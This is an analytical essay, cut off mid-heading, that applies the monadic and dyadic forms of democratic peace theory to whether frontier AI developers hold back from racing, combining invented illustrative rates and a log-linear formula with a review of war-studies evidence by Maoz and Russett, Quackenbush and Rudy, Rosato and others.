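# Monadic and dyadic claims about AI developers: does restraint from racing depend on who the rival is?

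## What do the monadic and dyadic claims say, for states and for AI developers?

Democratic peace theory is the claim in political science that democracies rarely, if ever, go to war with one another. Immanuel Kant described a peaceful union of republics in the 1790s, when hardly any state was a democracy in the modern sense. Statistical work began in 1964 with the criminologist Dean Babst. He reviewed 116 major wars between 1789 and 1941 and found none between two independent states with elected governments, according to Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a research brief from Stanford University.

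The theory comes in three forms. The monadic form holds that democracies are more peaceful than other states, whoever they are dealing with. The dyadic form holds that democracies are peaceful mainly towards other democracies. (A dyad is a pair, here two states treated as one unit of observation.) The systemic form holds that war becomes rarer worldwide as the share of democracies rises. Researchers have found far more support for the dyadic form than for the monadic one, so Democracy Action Lab presents the theory as a prediction about pairs of states, under which democracies need not be any less belligerent overall.

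Writers can easily shift from one form of the claim to another without noticing. Kant argued that citizens of a republic are reluctant to risk their own lives in war, and people still cite this as a reason for the democratic peace. But Gartzke and Weisiger (2012), in *Permanent Friends?*, point out that the argument implies a monadic pattern, since citizens should still be reluctant when the enemy is a dictatorship. They add that an explanation of the monadic pattern typically fails to explain the dyadic one, and vice versa.

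Ray (2001), in *Integrating Levels of Analysis in World Politics*, points out that if democracies never started wars, they would never start wars against each other, but the reverse does not follow. Democracies could keep perfect peace among themselves and still attack dictatorships as readily as dictatorships attack one another. Peace between democracies also does not guarantee less war overall as democracy spreads. Gleditsch (2008), in *Peace and Democracy*, explains that when democracies are few, each new one mostly creates mixed pairs of one democracy and one non-democracy. If mixed pairs are the most prone to war, the total amount of war rises before it falls.

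### Frontier developers and racing

A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. American examples are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Racing means developing or releasing models faster, or with less safety work, than a developer would if it had no rivals. A company that releases a model every two months is not racing if it would do the same without rivals, while a slower company is racing if it drops a month of testing to beat a competitor.

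Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives two reasons why laboratories would race towards a technology they consider dangerous. Each laboratory improves its chance at a commercial prize by arriving earlier, and each bears only part of the catastrophic risk that its own speed adds, because a disaster at any one of them would destroy what all of them have at stake. In Gan's worked example, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. With a common rule on how much computing power each may put into capability research, they would take 69 months. Gan took the 18 months from a published scenario, so the difference between the two figures is an illustration, not an estimate.

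Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe a firm's worry that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. They add that rivals who share an interest in avoiding a disaster can sometimes restrain one another. In their model, a firm can race at full speed, pause completely, or pace itself so that capability stays in step with safety. Amodei (2026), writing as chief executive of Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, uses "pacing" similarly, to mean slowing capability gains without stopping development.

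Restraint is accepting delay or cost to keep safety work in step with capability. Defection is racing after restraint has been promised or has become the settled expectation. Restraint may depend on the other side. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that, in a laboratory game about an AI race, players' choices between safe and unsafe development depended on what their opponent had just done. That is a response to a rival's last move, whereas the monadic and dyadic claims concern what kind of rival it is.

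### The claims about developers

No published work appears to have applied the monadic–dyadic distinction to AI developers, so anyone who does so has to build the argument from research on war, models of races, and the companies' own conduct.

Suppose a careful developer has a new model ready, its safety team asks for two more months, and a rival is about to release something comparable. The monadic claim is that a careful developer is more likely than others to grant the two months, whoever the rival is. The dyadic claim is that this difference appears mainly when the rival is careful too, and that against a careless rival a careful developer releases its model about as readily as any other developer would.

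A careful developer is one that an observer classes as safety-minded by a stated, checkable rule. The observer has to fix the rule before looking at how the developer treats its rivals. Otherwise, racing would itself disqualify a company as careful, and pairs of careful developers would refrain from racing by definition. Researchers who study war face the same problem. In *Evaluating the Monadic Democratic Peace*, Quackenbush and Rudy (2006) count a state as a democracy if it scores at least 5 on a standard scale of political regimes that runs from −10 to 10. They found consistent results with cut-offs of 6 and 7.

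A third possibility is field-wide conditional restraint, in which a developer holds back only if every relevant rival does. (This differs from the systemic form of the democratic peace, which concerns the total amount of conflict, not the conditions under which any state shows restraint.) Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, contains a commitment of this type. Anthropic commits to match or exceed its competitors' overall reduction of risk for its most capable models, and to delay development and deployment until it can. The commitment applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.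 Anthropic remains free to hold back in other circumstances, but this commitment does not require it to.

Earlier versions of the policy look more monadic. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, observes that Anthropic used to present some of its current recommendations for the whole industry as its own commitments. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the text had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones.

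### A formula and two invented worlds

A short formula keeps the monadic and dyadic claims apart:

log(rate of racing in a pair) = a + b(Ci + Cj) + d(Ci × Cj)

Here i and j are the two developers, and C is 1 for a careful developer and 0 for any other. The rate of racing is the chance that, in a given quarter, at least one of the two races against the other. When neither developer is careful, only a remains, so a is the baseline. The sum Ci + Cj counts the careful developers in the pair, so its coefficient b measures what each one contributes whoever the other is. The monadic claim is that b is negative. The product Ci × Cj equals 1 only when both are careful, so its coefficient d measures what the combination adds to their separate contributions. The dyadic claim is that d is negative and b is close to zero. Quackenbush and Rudy use the same kind of product to look for dyadic effects among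 states, multiplying the less democratic state's score by the more democratic state's score.

Some invented rates show how the formula works.

| Pair | Monadic world | Dyadic world |
|---|---|---|
| No careful member | 10% | 10% |
| One careful member (mixed pair) | 5% | 10% |
| Two careful members | 2.5% | 2% |

In the monadic world, each careful member halves the rate, so b = ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 and d = 0. In the dyadic world, b = 0 and d = ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61.

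Pairs of careful developers race least in both worlds, and by nearly the same margin, so seeing two of them go years without racing each other would tell us almost nothing about which world they were in. Mixed pairs distinguish the claims because their rate of racing is 5% in the monadic world and 10% in the dyadic one. Quackenbush and Rudy report that scholars of war generally hold a similar view, treating conflict in mixed pairs as the ultimate test of whether democracies are more peaceful than other states.

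Restraint could also be partly monadic and partly dyadic. *Assessing the Dyadic Nature of the Democratic Peace, 1918–88* (Rousseau and colleagues, 1996) examines whether the effect among states is purely dyadic, monadic, or a mixture. Rates of 10%, 8% and 2% would be a mixture with a small b and a large d. It is also possible for b to be positive, with careful developers racing more against careless ones than careless developers race against each other. Gleditsch infers this pattern for states. If democracies go to war as often as other states do, but not with each other, then mixed pairs must fight more than pairs of non-democracies.

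A mixed pair of one careful and one careless company may race only because the careless one does, and a single rate for the pair hides this. Ray makes the same complaint about ordinary pair data on war, which obscure "who does what to whom", and recommends directed pairs, which record A's conduct towards B separately from B's conduct towards A. The same reasoning applies to AI developers. A careful company that finishes its tests while a careless rival rushes shows the restraint that the monadic claim predicts, even though the pair counts as racing.

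The logarithm makes b a proportional effect, so the formula can express "each careful member halves the rate" without d. In percentage points, the first careful member in the monadic world lowers the rate by 5 and the second by only 2.5, so an analyst who added effects instead of multiplying them would find an interaction between the two members that the formula does not contain.

### How averages mislead

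Because pairs are awkward to study, a researcher might take the shortcut of comparing each developer's average rate of racing across all its rivals. An invented example has six developers in the dyadic world, three of them careful. A careful developer has a rate of 2% with each of its two careful rivals and 10% with each of the other three, so its average is (2 × 2% + 3 × 10%) / 5 = 6.8%. A developer that is not careful has a rate of 10% with every rival, so its average is 10%.

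On these figures, careful developers race about a third less than the rest, entirely because each holds back against its two careful rivals. No developer in this example holds back against a careless rival, so the restraint is not monadic, although the lower overall rate makes it look that way.

The same calculation for the monadic world gives 4% for careful developers and 7% for the others. The gap between the two groups is 3 percentage points in the monadic world and 3.2 in the dyadic one, so it is slightly larger in the world with no monadic effect. With three developers of each kind, every developer belongs to exactly three mixed pairs. The mixed rate therefore has the same weight in both averages and cancels out when they are compared, although it is the only number that could have distinguished the two claims.

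A developer's average can also improve because its rivals change, even if its own dispositions stay the same. In the dyadic world, a careful developer averages 10% if none of its five rivals is careful, 8.4% if one is, and 3.6% if four are. Ray raises a related objection to studies of the whole international system, which is that one cannot tell from total conflict whether it comes from democracies attacking autocracies, autocracies attacking democracies, or fighting within either group.

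### Why the difference matters in practice

Six developers form fifteen pairs. The next table gives the average racing rate across all fifteen pairs as more developers become careful. Its last column assumes every pair stays at 10% until all six developers are careful, then drops to 2%.

| Careful developers | Monadic world | Dyadic world | Field-wide condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
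| 1 | 8.3% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 8.4% | 10% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 4.7% | 10% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 2% | 2% |

If the monadic claim is right, it is useful to improve each developer separately, through better testing, stronger internal oversight, or leaders who care more about safety, because the first company to change already races less against everyone. If the dyadic claim is right, the first company's change has no effect on racing, and the second's reduces racing only between those two. The useful work is then with particular pairs of developers, and it matters a great deal which pair comes first. Each developer has to be able to see that the other is careful, so measures such as outside inspection and checkable promises become important. Under a field-wide condition, where restraint requires every developer to change, even an excellent understanding between two companies achieves nothing while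 a third holds out, and effort should go to the last holdout or to a rule that binds everybody.

The claims are about how developers behave, and restraint by one developer may not reduce risk much. In Gan's model, when a single laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk across the industry falls by less than it would if they were all bound to that pace. A developer could be restrained in the monadic sense, whoever its rivals were, and still leave most of the danger in place.

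## How strong is the evidence that democracies hold back mainly towards one another?

Most of the statistical evidence comes from tables in which each row is one pair of states in one year. Researchers record whether the two states clashed, how democratic each was, and other factors that might matter, such as a shared border or an alliance. Wars are so rare that many studies instead count militarized interstate disputes, in which governments threaten, display or use military force. These range from a warning backed by warships to a world war. Most researchers classify regimes using Polity, the scale from −10 to 10 described earlier.

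### How rarely democracies fight each other

Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, examined which of seven conditions were associated with the outbreak of war across all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965. These included similar power, alliance membership and lack of democracy, but geographical contiguity (roughly, being neighbours) mattered most. Bremer also found that pairs without any democracy were more likely to go to war than pairs with at least one. The latter group includes mixed pairs as well as fully democratic ones, and the finding later became central to the argument over the monadic claim.

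Maoz and Russett (1993), in *Normative and Structural Causes of Democratic Peace, 1946-1986*, looked only at pairs that could plausibly fight, meaning neighbours and pairs that included a major power. These pairs accounted for 36,162 pair-years, about an eighth of the total, but around three quarters of the disputes. They found no wars between democracies. Democracies had 15 disputes with one another in the whole period, 14 of them among the plausible pairs.

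Pairs of democracies still had fewer disputes than other pairs after Maoz and Russett allowed for wealth, economic growth, alliances, borders and relative military strength. The size of the difference depends on which pairs are compared. Among pairs with short-lived regimes but strong institutional limits on their leaders, a dispute occurred in 0.95% of pair-years when both states were democracies and in 3.82% otherwise. The result was less consistent when Maoz and Russett ran the same tests on a second list, which contains only international crises with a high risk of fighting. In those tests, joint democracy mattered when they divided states into democracies and the rest, but not when they used a continuous score of democracy.

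Quackenbush and Rudy studied 193,404 pair-years over a much longer period, 1816 to 2001. In their basic model, the odds of a dispute are about 56% lower for two democracies than for other pairs (the coefficient is −0.83, and e to the power of −0.83 is 0.44). The model controls for distance, the balance of power, the similarity of the two states' alliances, and the time since their last dispute.

"Other pairs" includes both mixed pairs and pairs of autocracies, though. John Oneal and Bruce Russett separated them in a 1997 study of the years 1950 to 1985 by entering each state's democracy score separately, and wrote that "democracies and autocracies fight like cats and dogs". A higher score for the less democratic state went with fewer disputes, while a higher score for the more democratic state went with more, because it widened the gap between them.

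Quackenbush and Rudy got much the same result with data covering a longer period. They put the yearly chance of a dispute at 0.35% for two full democracies, 1.08% for a full democracy and a full autocracy, and 0.32% for two full autocracies. The last figure is a problem for democratic peace theory, because if two autocracies are as peaceful towards each other as two democracies, states may keep the peace because their governments are similar, whether or not they are democratic.

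The test for a dyadic effect, which uses the product of the two states' scores, does not settle the question. A higher product went with fewer disputes, but on a scale from −10 to 10 the product is 100 both for two full democracies and for two full autocracies. Only a scale that starts at zero, such as the 0 and 1 for careful and other developers, gives a product that singles out one kind of pair.

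Evidence on wars separates the effect of democracy from the effect of having similar governments better than evidence on minor disputes does. *An Interactive Model of the Democratic Peace* (Altman, Rojas-de-Galarreta and Urdinez, 2018) reports estimates by the political scientist D. Scott Bennett. Compared with mixed pairs of one democracy and one autocracy, autocratic pairs were 35% less likely to have a conflict and democratic pairs 55% less likely, which puts democratic pairs about 31% below autocratic ones. For wars alone, democratic pairs were 82% below autocratic ones. Similarity may therefore explain a good part of why democracies have fewer minor disputes with each other, but much less of why they have fewer wars.

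Altman and colleagues ran their own test using a newer measure of democracy, from the Varieties of Democracy project, and did not divide countries into democracies and non-democracies. For each pair of countries, they calculated the average democracy score and the gap between the two scores. A higher average and a smaller gap were each associated with a lower chance of both disputes and wars. According to Democracy Action Lab, they concluded in the version published in 2021 that similarity alone is not enough for peace.

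### Are democracies more peaceful in general?

The political scientist R. J. Rummel argued from 1983 onwards that democracies are less violent towards everyone. He thought researchers should measure the severity of a democracy's wars rather than count them, because a democracy that is attacked has to fight. In 1995 he found that democracies had far fewer battle deaths on average than other regimes.

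Quackenbush and Rudy repeated the comparison, controlling for military power. They estimated that a democracy loses 5,985 soldiers in an average war, compared with 22,302 for a non-democracy, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also counted enemy deaths, which Rummel had not. They estimated that a democracy kills 52,325 enemy soldiers, compared with 11,016 for a non-democracy. Democracies seem to be better at fighting wars, which would explain their low losses even if they showed no restraint.

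Kenneth Benoit's "Democracies Really Are More Pacific (in General)" (1996) also supported Rummel's view. Quackenbush and Rudy describe its evidence, which covers 1960 to 1980, as stronger than Bremer's. Ray's *Does Democracy Cause Peace* (1998) listed eight sets of authors whose work cast some doubt on the common view that democracies are as prone to conflict as other states. In the late 1990s the monadic claim looked as if it might be gaining support.

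Part of that support has since weakened. Buhaug (2005), in *Dangerous Dyads Revisited*, reran Bremer's analysis with updated data. He suspected that Bremer's statistical model was at fault, because it did not allow for the fact that a pair's conduct in one year resembles its conduct in the year before. Changing the model made fairly little difference. Changing the measure of democracy made a large one, and Bremer's monadic result did not survive it. Quackenbush and Rudy add that with a Polity-based measure the relationship reversed direction. (They also say that better models made the effect of regime type disappear, which is hard to square with Buhaug's own summary.)

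The choice of measure matters so much because researchers have no agreed list of democracies. Altman and colleagues cite a count of at least 18 ways researchers have used Polity to separate democracies from other states. Maoz and Russett built their own index partly because a simpler one gave white-ruled Rhodesia and South Africa 7 points out of 10 for democracy. The simpler index would have counted 338 more country-years as democratic. The dyadic finding has held up under several of these definitions, unlike the monadic one.

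The most direct evidence against the monadic claim comes from records of who started each dispute, which Quackenbush and Rudy analysed using directed pairs. The table shows their results as an index, where 100 is the chance that one non-democracy starts a dispute with another.

| Possible initiator | Possible target | Chance of starting a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Non-democracy | Non-democracy | 100 |
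| Democracy | Non-democracy | 132 |
| Non-democracy | Democracy | 180 |
| Democracy | Democracy | 84 |

A democracy is more likely than a non-democracy to start a dispute with a non-democracy (132 against 100), but less than half as likely to start one with a democracy (84 against 180). This pattern is dyadic restraint, and it hints that democracies may be less restrained than non-democracies towards everyone else. Non-democracies are also more likely to target democracies than each other, so Rummel was right that many of democracies' disputes begin with the other side. In the published version of 2009, Quackenbush and Rudy tried four measures of democracy and again found little or no support for the monadic claim.

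The table also shows how much the size of the dyadic effect depends on the comparison. Two democracies are only 16% less likely to start a dispute with each other than two non-democracies. Most of the effect comes from the high rate of disputes between democracies and non-democracies.

### Why democracies can fight as often as other states

Statistical evidence supports the earlier inference that mixed pairs must fight more than pairs of non-democracies. Gartzke and Weisiger credit two 1997 studies, one by Arvid Raknerud and Håvard Hegre and one by Nils Petter Gleditsch and Hegre, with the first evidence that mixed pairs are more prone to conflict than either two democracies or two non-democracies.

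Democracies can clash as often as other states even if they never clash with one another. In an invented example, there are twelve states, three of them democracies. A pair of democracies never clashes, a pair of non-democracies clashes in 3% of years, and a mixed pair clashes in 4%. Each democracy faces nine non-democracies, so it can expect 9 × 4% = 0.36 clashes a year. Each non-democracy faces three democracies and eight other non-democracies, so it can also expect 3 × 4% + 8 × 3% = 0.36.

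The balance depends on the mix of rivals, as the averages for developers do. If six of the twelve states are democracies and the rates stay the same, a democracy can expect 0.24 clashes a year and a non-democracy 0.39, so democracies would now look peaceful in general in a comparison of totals. A monadic result can therefore appear or disappear depending on the period a study covers.

Coalitions can also inflate the number of mixed pairs. Maoz and Russett explain that a dispute with three states on one side and four on the other produces twelve pairs in dispute. If democracies tend to join each other's wars against autocracies, one war creates many mixed pairs and no democratic ones. But joining cannot fully explain why mixed pairs have the most disputes, because Quackenbush and Rudy found the same pattern after leaving out states that joined a dispute after it began.

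### Crises that arise and violence that starts

The studies so far mostly treat a clash as a single event. *Assessing the Dyadic Nature of the Democratic Peace, 1918–88*, by Rousseau, Gelpi, Reiter and Huth, divides it into two steps. First a crisis arises between two states, and then one of them may use violence. A state can hold back at one step but not the other.

Their design differs from the usual one in two ways. They observed individual states rather than pairs, so they could directly compare the effect of a state's own regime with the effect of facing a democratic opponent. They also accounted for each state's satisfaction with the status quo. A government that is happy with its borders and standing has little to gain from force, whatever its regime. If democracies were more often satisfied between 1918 and 1988, having been on the winning side of two world wars, a study that ignored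 satisfaction would wrongly attribute some of its effect on peace to democracy.

Rousseau and colleagues found that once in a crisis, a democracy held back from using force first mainly when its opponent was also a democracy. But they also found evidence of a strong monadic effect on whether crises arose at all.

Quackenbush and Rudy describe the same article differently. They say that dyadic effects were stronger at both steps, and that a weak effect of having one democracy disappeared after controlling for satisfaction. They may have meant that it disappeared only at the violence step, which would fit both descriptions. Rousseau and colleagues are the better guide to their own results, but the finding is not firm, given how differently later specialists read it.

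The two steps matter because a study that looks only at what happens inside crises could miss a monadic effect on how often they occur. Suppose that a democracy has a crisis with a certain autocracy in 6% of years, another autocracy would have one in 10% of years, and half of all crises turn violent in either case. The democracy then fights in 3% of years and the autocracy in 5%. A researcher who began with a list of crises would see the same rate of violence for both regimes and find no monadic restraint. Democracies could even look unusually violent in such a study, because if they stay out of minor quarrels, the crises they do enter will be the ones they care about most.

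Other research on the early stage is mixed. According to Quackenbush and Rudy, Jean-Sébastien Rioux found in 1998 that democracies were less likely to initiate crises, and Paul Huth and Todd Allee found in 2002 that they were more willing to negotiate over territory. But according to Democracy Action Lab, Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali concluded in 1989 that democracies start and join disputes as often as other states but are less likely to escalate them to war. That puts the monadic restraint at the later stage, where Rousseau and colleagues found mostly dyadic restraint.

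Some of this disagreement may come from what researchers count as a crisis or a dispute. Maoz and Russett compared their lists of disputes and crises and found that only 27% of the pair-years with a dispute were also on the crisis list. Many disputes are gestures that nobody expects to lead to war. Democracies could plausibly make as many of these gestures as other states and still get into fewer crises, though none of these studies tested that directly.

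### Few pairs and few wars

In his 1994 article "The Insignificance of the Liberal Peace", David Spiro objected that war between any two states is rare and that for much of history there were few pairs of democracies, so chance alone could have produced a record with no wars between democracies.

Maoz and Russett's figures give the objection some support. One of their main samples contains 3,837 pair-years in which both states were democracies. For other pairs in that sample, they report war in 0.12% of pair-years in one group and 0.03% in another. At those rates, 3,837 pair-years would be expected to include between one and five pair-years of war. The chance of seeing none is about 1% at the higher rate and about 32% at the lower. Maoz and Russett could not calculate a margin of error for the effect of democracy on war, because their data contained no wars between democracies.

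The shortage of disputes between democracies is much stronger statistical evidence than the more famous absence of wars, because disputes are more common. Disputes occurred in 714 of the 36,162 plausible pair-years, or about 2%. At that rate, the 3,837 democratic pair-years should contain about 76 disputes, and Maoz and Russett found 14. Disputes come in clusters, so those 76 would not all be independent. But even if only a quarter of them were, luck would be a very poor explanation for a gap of that size.

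### Shared interests and the Cold War

Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa argued that shared interests, rather than shared democracy, kept the peace between democracies. Most pairs of democracies that researchers can study existed during the Cold War, when the democracies faced a common opponent and formed alliances against it.

Maoz and Russett controlled for alliances, including indirect ones through the United States. Alliances lowered the odds of a dispute by about 40%, and joint democracy still had an effect of its own. But their data end in 1986 and cover only Cold War years. Quackenbush and Rudy's data start in 1816 and include a measure of how similar two states' alliances are, so their result is a better answer to Farber and Gowa.

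It is less clear whether the peace has been equally strong throughout. Gartzke and Weisiger argue that democracies cooperate when they are few and autocracies threaten them, and that differences among democracies matter more as the threat recedes. They cite two studies that found a weaker democratic peace after the Cold War. Dafoe, Oneal and Russett reported the reverse in *The Democratic Peace* (2013). Using corrected data and tests, they found that pairs of democracies became more peaceful as the share of democracies in the world grew after 1816. If they are right, the peace is hard to explain as a by-product of democracies being a threatened minority.

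Gartzke (2000) argued more generally that states may keep the peace because they want similar things and have no motive to fight, not because democratic institutions or norms restrain them. In earlier work, he had measured similarity of preferences by how often two states voted alike in the United Nations General Assembly. Oneal and Russett called the findings of that work flawed, and Gartzke defended the argument. The dispute is difficult to resolve with data because democracy may be one reason two governments want similar things. If so, holding preferences constant also removes part of the effect of democracy.

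Christopher Layne used archival evidence to study four occasions on which democracies came close to war, including the Anglo-American confrontations over the *Trent* in 1861 and Venezuela's border in 1895. According to Democracy Action Lab's summary, the leaders weighed power and national interest, and there was little sign of a norm against fighting a fellow democracy. Four cases cannot overturn a pattern in thousands of pair-years, but they suggest that some of the peace owed more to luck than the averages imply.

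### Markets and other hidden causes

In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Gartzke argued that economic development, open financial markets and shared commercial interests, rather than democracy, explain why advanced states rarely fight one another. In his account, conquest gains little where wealth is mobile and intangible, and financial markets give governments ways to settle disputes without fighting. Rich market economies are mostly democracies, so the two explanations predict peace among nearly the same pairs of states.

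Maoz and Russett controlled for wealth and growth and still found an effect of democracy, but they had no measure of financial openness. Dafoe and two colleagues reran the analyses behind several challenges to the democratic peace after correcting the coding and the treatment of missing data, and concluded that the pattern is robust. Two of the three had spent years defending the democratic peace, so their critics could reasonably want someone else to check the results.

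In *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, Imai and Lo (2021) examined how powerful an unmeasured factor would have to be to account for the whole association between democracy and peace, instead of adding another rival explanation to a regression. They calculated that the factor would have to be 47 times more prevalent in democratic pairs than in other pairs. By their estimate, this makes the association at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer.

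To explain the peace alone, a factor that a pair either has or lacks would have to be 47 times as common among democratic pairs as among other pairs. If 2% of other pairs had the factor, 94% of democratic pairs would need to have it. If more than about 2.1% of other pairs had it, the factor would fall short even if every democratic pair had it. Shared alliances and strong trade links are surely more common than that among other pairs, so neither could explain the peace alone.

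The figure applies only to explaining away the association completely, and a weaker factor could still account for a good part of it. Imai and Lo also compare democratic pairs with all other pairs, including the conflict-prone pairs of one democracy and one autocracy. Their result shows that democratic pairs differ from the rest, but not whether they are peaceful because both states are democracies or because the two states are similar. It also provides no evidence about whether a single democracy is more peaceful than a single autocracy.

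### Common enemies

Nearly all of this research treats each pair of states as a separate case. In *Triangulating War*, Campbell, Cranmer and Desmarais (2018) object that conflicts are connected. Suppose two democracies are each in dispute with the same autocracy. If they also fought each other, both would have to divide their forces, and the autocracy could win more easily. This gives them a reason to stay at peace, and two autocracies with a democratic enemy would have the same reason. Because disputes between democracies and autocracies are common, states of the same type often share enemies, which could explain the peace between them.

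To test this, Campbell and colleagues treated states as points in a network and disputes as the lines between them. They counted how often two states of one type were in dispute with the same state of the other type, and how often those two were also in dispute with each other, which closes the triangle. Cranmer and Desmarais had earlier found that shared enemies were fairly common and closed triangles extremely rare. Once the model accounted for common enemies, the evidence for both a democratic peace and an autocratic peace disappeared. Pairs of democracies appeared more prone to conflict than mixed pairs.

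The objection about common enemies is harder to answer than the others. One reply is that common enemies may be a way democracy produces peace rather than a competing explanation for it. If being a democracy brings a state into conflict with autocracies, two democracies will tend to share enemies, and sharing enemies will keep them at peace. A model that holds common enemies constant would then remove part of the effect it was meant to measure. Campbell and colleagues accept much of this reasoning, since they trace the shared enemies to quarrels between unlike regimes. But they would say that the peace then has little to do with anything special about democracy.

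If Campbell and colleagues are right, the peace between democracies should weaken when their common enemy goes away. Dafoe and colleagues found that it grew stronger as democracies spread, which counts against this view. So does Imai and Lo's result that a common enemy would have to be 47 times more prevalent in democratic pairs to account for the peace. Neither result fully answers the objection, because Campbell and colleagues also question whether pairs are separate observations. If they are not, standard pair studies overstate how much evidence they have.

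### How much stronger the dyadic finding is

The evidence for the dyadic finding is much stronger than the evidence for the monadic one. The dyadic finding has held up across different periods, measures of democracy and types of conflict, and typical estimates put the rate of disputes between two democracies at around half the rate for other pairs. The monadic finding changes sign depending on the measure used. Only the network studies seriously challenge this difference in the quality of the evidence.

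The evidence that democracies hold back mainly towards one another applies mostly to the later stage of conflict, when a state decides whether to threaten or use force. For the earlier stage, when relations deteriorate into a crisis, Rousseau and colleagues give a real but contested reason to think that democracies hold back towards all states. Anyone applying the distinction to AI developers therefore has to say which stage racing resembles. A developer's decision to break a promise of restraint is like the later stage, while being drawn into a close rivalry is like the earlier one, where the monadic claim may still hold.

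The states also differ from the invented dyadic world, where mixed pairs race at the same rate as pairs with no careful member. Quackenbush and Rudy's chances are 0.32% for pairs with no democracy, 1.08% for pairs with one and 0.35% for pairs with two. With these figures, the earlier formula gives b ≈ 1.2 for each democracy's separate contribution and d ≈ −2.3 for the combination. The strongly negative d fits the dyadic claim, but b is well above zero, so the first democracy in a pair roughly triples the risk and the second brings it back down. If AI developers behaved the same way, the first company to become careful would face more racing than before, and racing would fall only when the second became careful too.

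## Why would restraint depend on the other side, and do those reasons hold for AI developers?

Maoz and Russett argue that an explanation of the democratic peace must account for both why democracies rarely fight one another and why they get into about as many conflicts as other states do. Likewise, a reason for two careful AI developers to hold back towards each other supports the dyadic claim only if it also explains why a careful developer would race against a careless one.

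### Citizens who pay for war

The oldest explanation is Kant's, in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that in a republic the citizens decide whether to go to war, and that they are cautious because they would have to fight, pay for the war, repair the damage and carry the debt afterwards. A ruler who treats the state as his property gives up none of his banquets or hunting by going to war, and can declare it for trivial reasons. The argument is monadic because it applies whoever the enemy is.

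The political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues in *The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory* (2003) that if the public's dislike of war constrained leaders, democracies would be more peaceful towards everyone, and they are not. He also doubts that most citizens suffer much from war. Leaving out the two world wars, a democracy lost more than 0.1% of its population in only 6% of cases, and less than 0.01% in 60% of cases. Among the wars that five militarily active democracies have fought since 1815, he identifies 15 in which the public faced no obvious threat. In 12 of them, the public either supported the war without prompting or went along once its leaders had made the case.

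Kant's reasoning applies to a developer only if the people who would suffer from racing have a say in how fast the company goes, and most of them don't. The general public would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe but has no vote in the company. Investors and executives do have a say, and they stand to gain if the company wins. Employees come closest to Kant's citizens because a disaster would hurt them too and they can refuse to do the work, but many of them also own shares.

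If employees or a board did have that power, their restraint would probably be monadic, as Kant's is. A careless rival's racing makes a developer's own restraint pointless only when the risks are very large. Suppose each company that races has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster that hits everybody. Holding back cuts the total risk from 2% to zero if the rival is not racing, and from 3.96% to 2% if it is, which is almost the same improvement. If each company's chance were 50%, holding back would cut the risk by 50 percentage points without a racing rival and by 25 with one. So at low levels of risk, a careful developer gains about as much safety from its own restraint whoever the rival is. A careless rival mainly makes holding back more commercially damaging.

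### Norms that a careless rival could exploit

Maoz and Russett's preferred explanation, which is about norms, rests on two assumptions. The first is that politicians in a democracy, who settle conflicts by compromise and can try again after losing an election, bring the same habits to foreign policy when they can. The second is that no higher authority protects states from each other, and every state puts its survival first. If a democracy offers compromise to a government used to getting its way by force, that government may take advantage, so the democracy adopts the other side's methods. The democracy is the one that changes its behaviour because moderation is easier to exploit than force. Two democracies do not fear that the other will exploit them, so both can go on compromising.

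This explanation is dyadic and the easiest to apply to AI. A careful developer that delays a model by two months gives a careless rival that time to win customers, staff and investment, so it may drop the delay. It has less to fear from a rival that also delays. For the explanation to hold, the developer would need to have a real habit of restraint already, face a serious risk of losing out to careless rivals, and have some way to tell which rivals share the habit.

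The explanation has a weakness even for states. By Maoz and Russett's reasoning, two non-democracies should be the most likely to escalate a conflict, because neither has a norm of compromise. But Quackenbush and Rudy found that mixed pairs have the most disputes. Rosato describes some versions of the theory that can explain this. An autocracy may press a democracy for concessions because it expects the democracy to give way, and the democracy, expecting the pressure, may strike first. Similarly, a careless AI company might time its launches to fall within a careful rival's known testing period, and the careful company might begin to rush in anticipation.

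It is also hard to know who shares the norm. Rosato draws on John Owen's study of ten crises between 1794 and 1898 in which the United States came close to war. In nine of them, American politicians disagreed about whether the other country was liberal. The exception was the crisis with Spain, which ended in war in 1898. Rosato also cites Ido Oren, who found that American opinion leaders stopped thinking of Imperial Germany as a democracy as relations worsened before the First World War. If Oren is right, hostility changed how Americans classified Germany, but the theory requires the classification to come first.

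Developers have at least as much reason to let their own interests influence how they judge a rival. A company losing customers to a competitor will find it easy to believe that the competitor is cutting corners. Its managers could then drop their restraint and sincerely describe this as a response to a careless rival. An observer would see a dyadic pattern in the managers' statements, although competition had caused both their judgement of the rival and their racing.

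Rosato's most uncomfortable evidence is that the United States worked covertly during the Cold War to bring down elected or partly democratic governments in Iran, Guatemala, Chile and several other countries, though none of them was communist. Defenders of the theory reply that officials acted in secret because they knew the public would object to open force against a democracy. Rosato answers that the officials themselves still showed no respect for a fellow democracy. He concedes that these cases cannot settle the matter, because the United States may have intervened even more often against non-democracies, though by his calculation it would take more than 30 such interventions to show a statistically significant difference.

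The equivalent for developers would be secret racing. Two careful companies could both announce a delay and appear to keep it while one continued training a stronger model for internal use. A training run is easier to hide than a coup, so a norm that worked only through fear of public disapproval would restrain developers less than it restrains governments.

### Checks that slow a leader down

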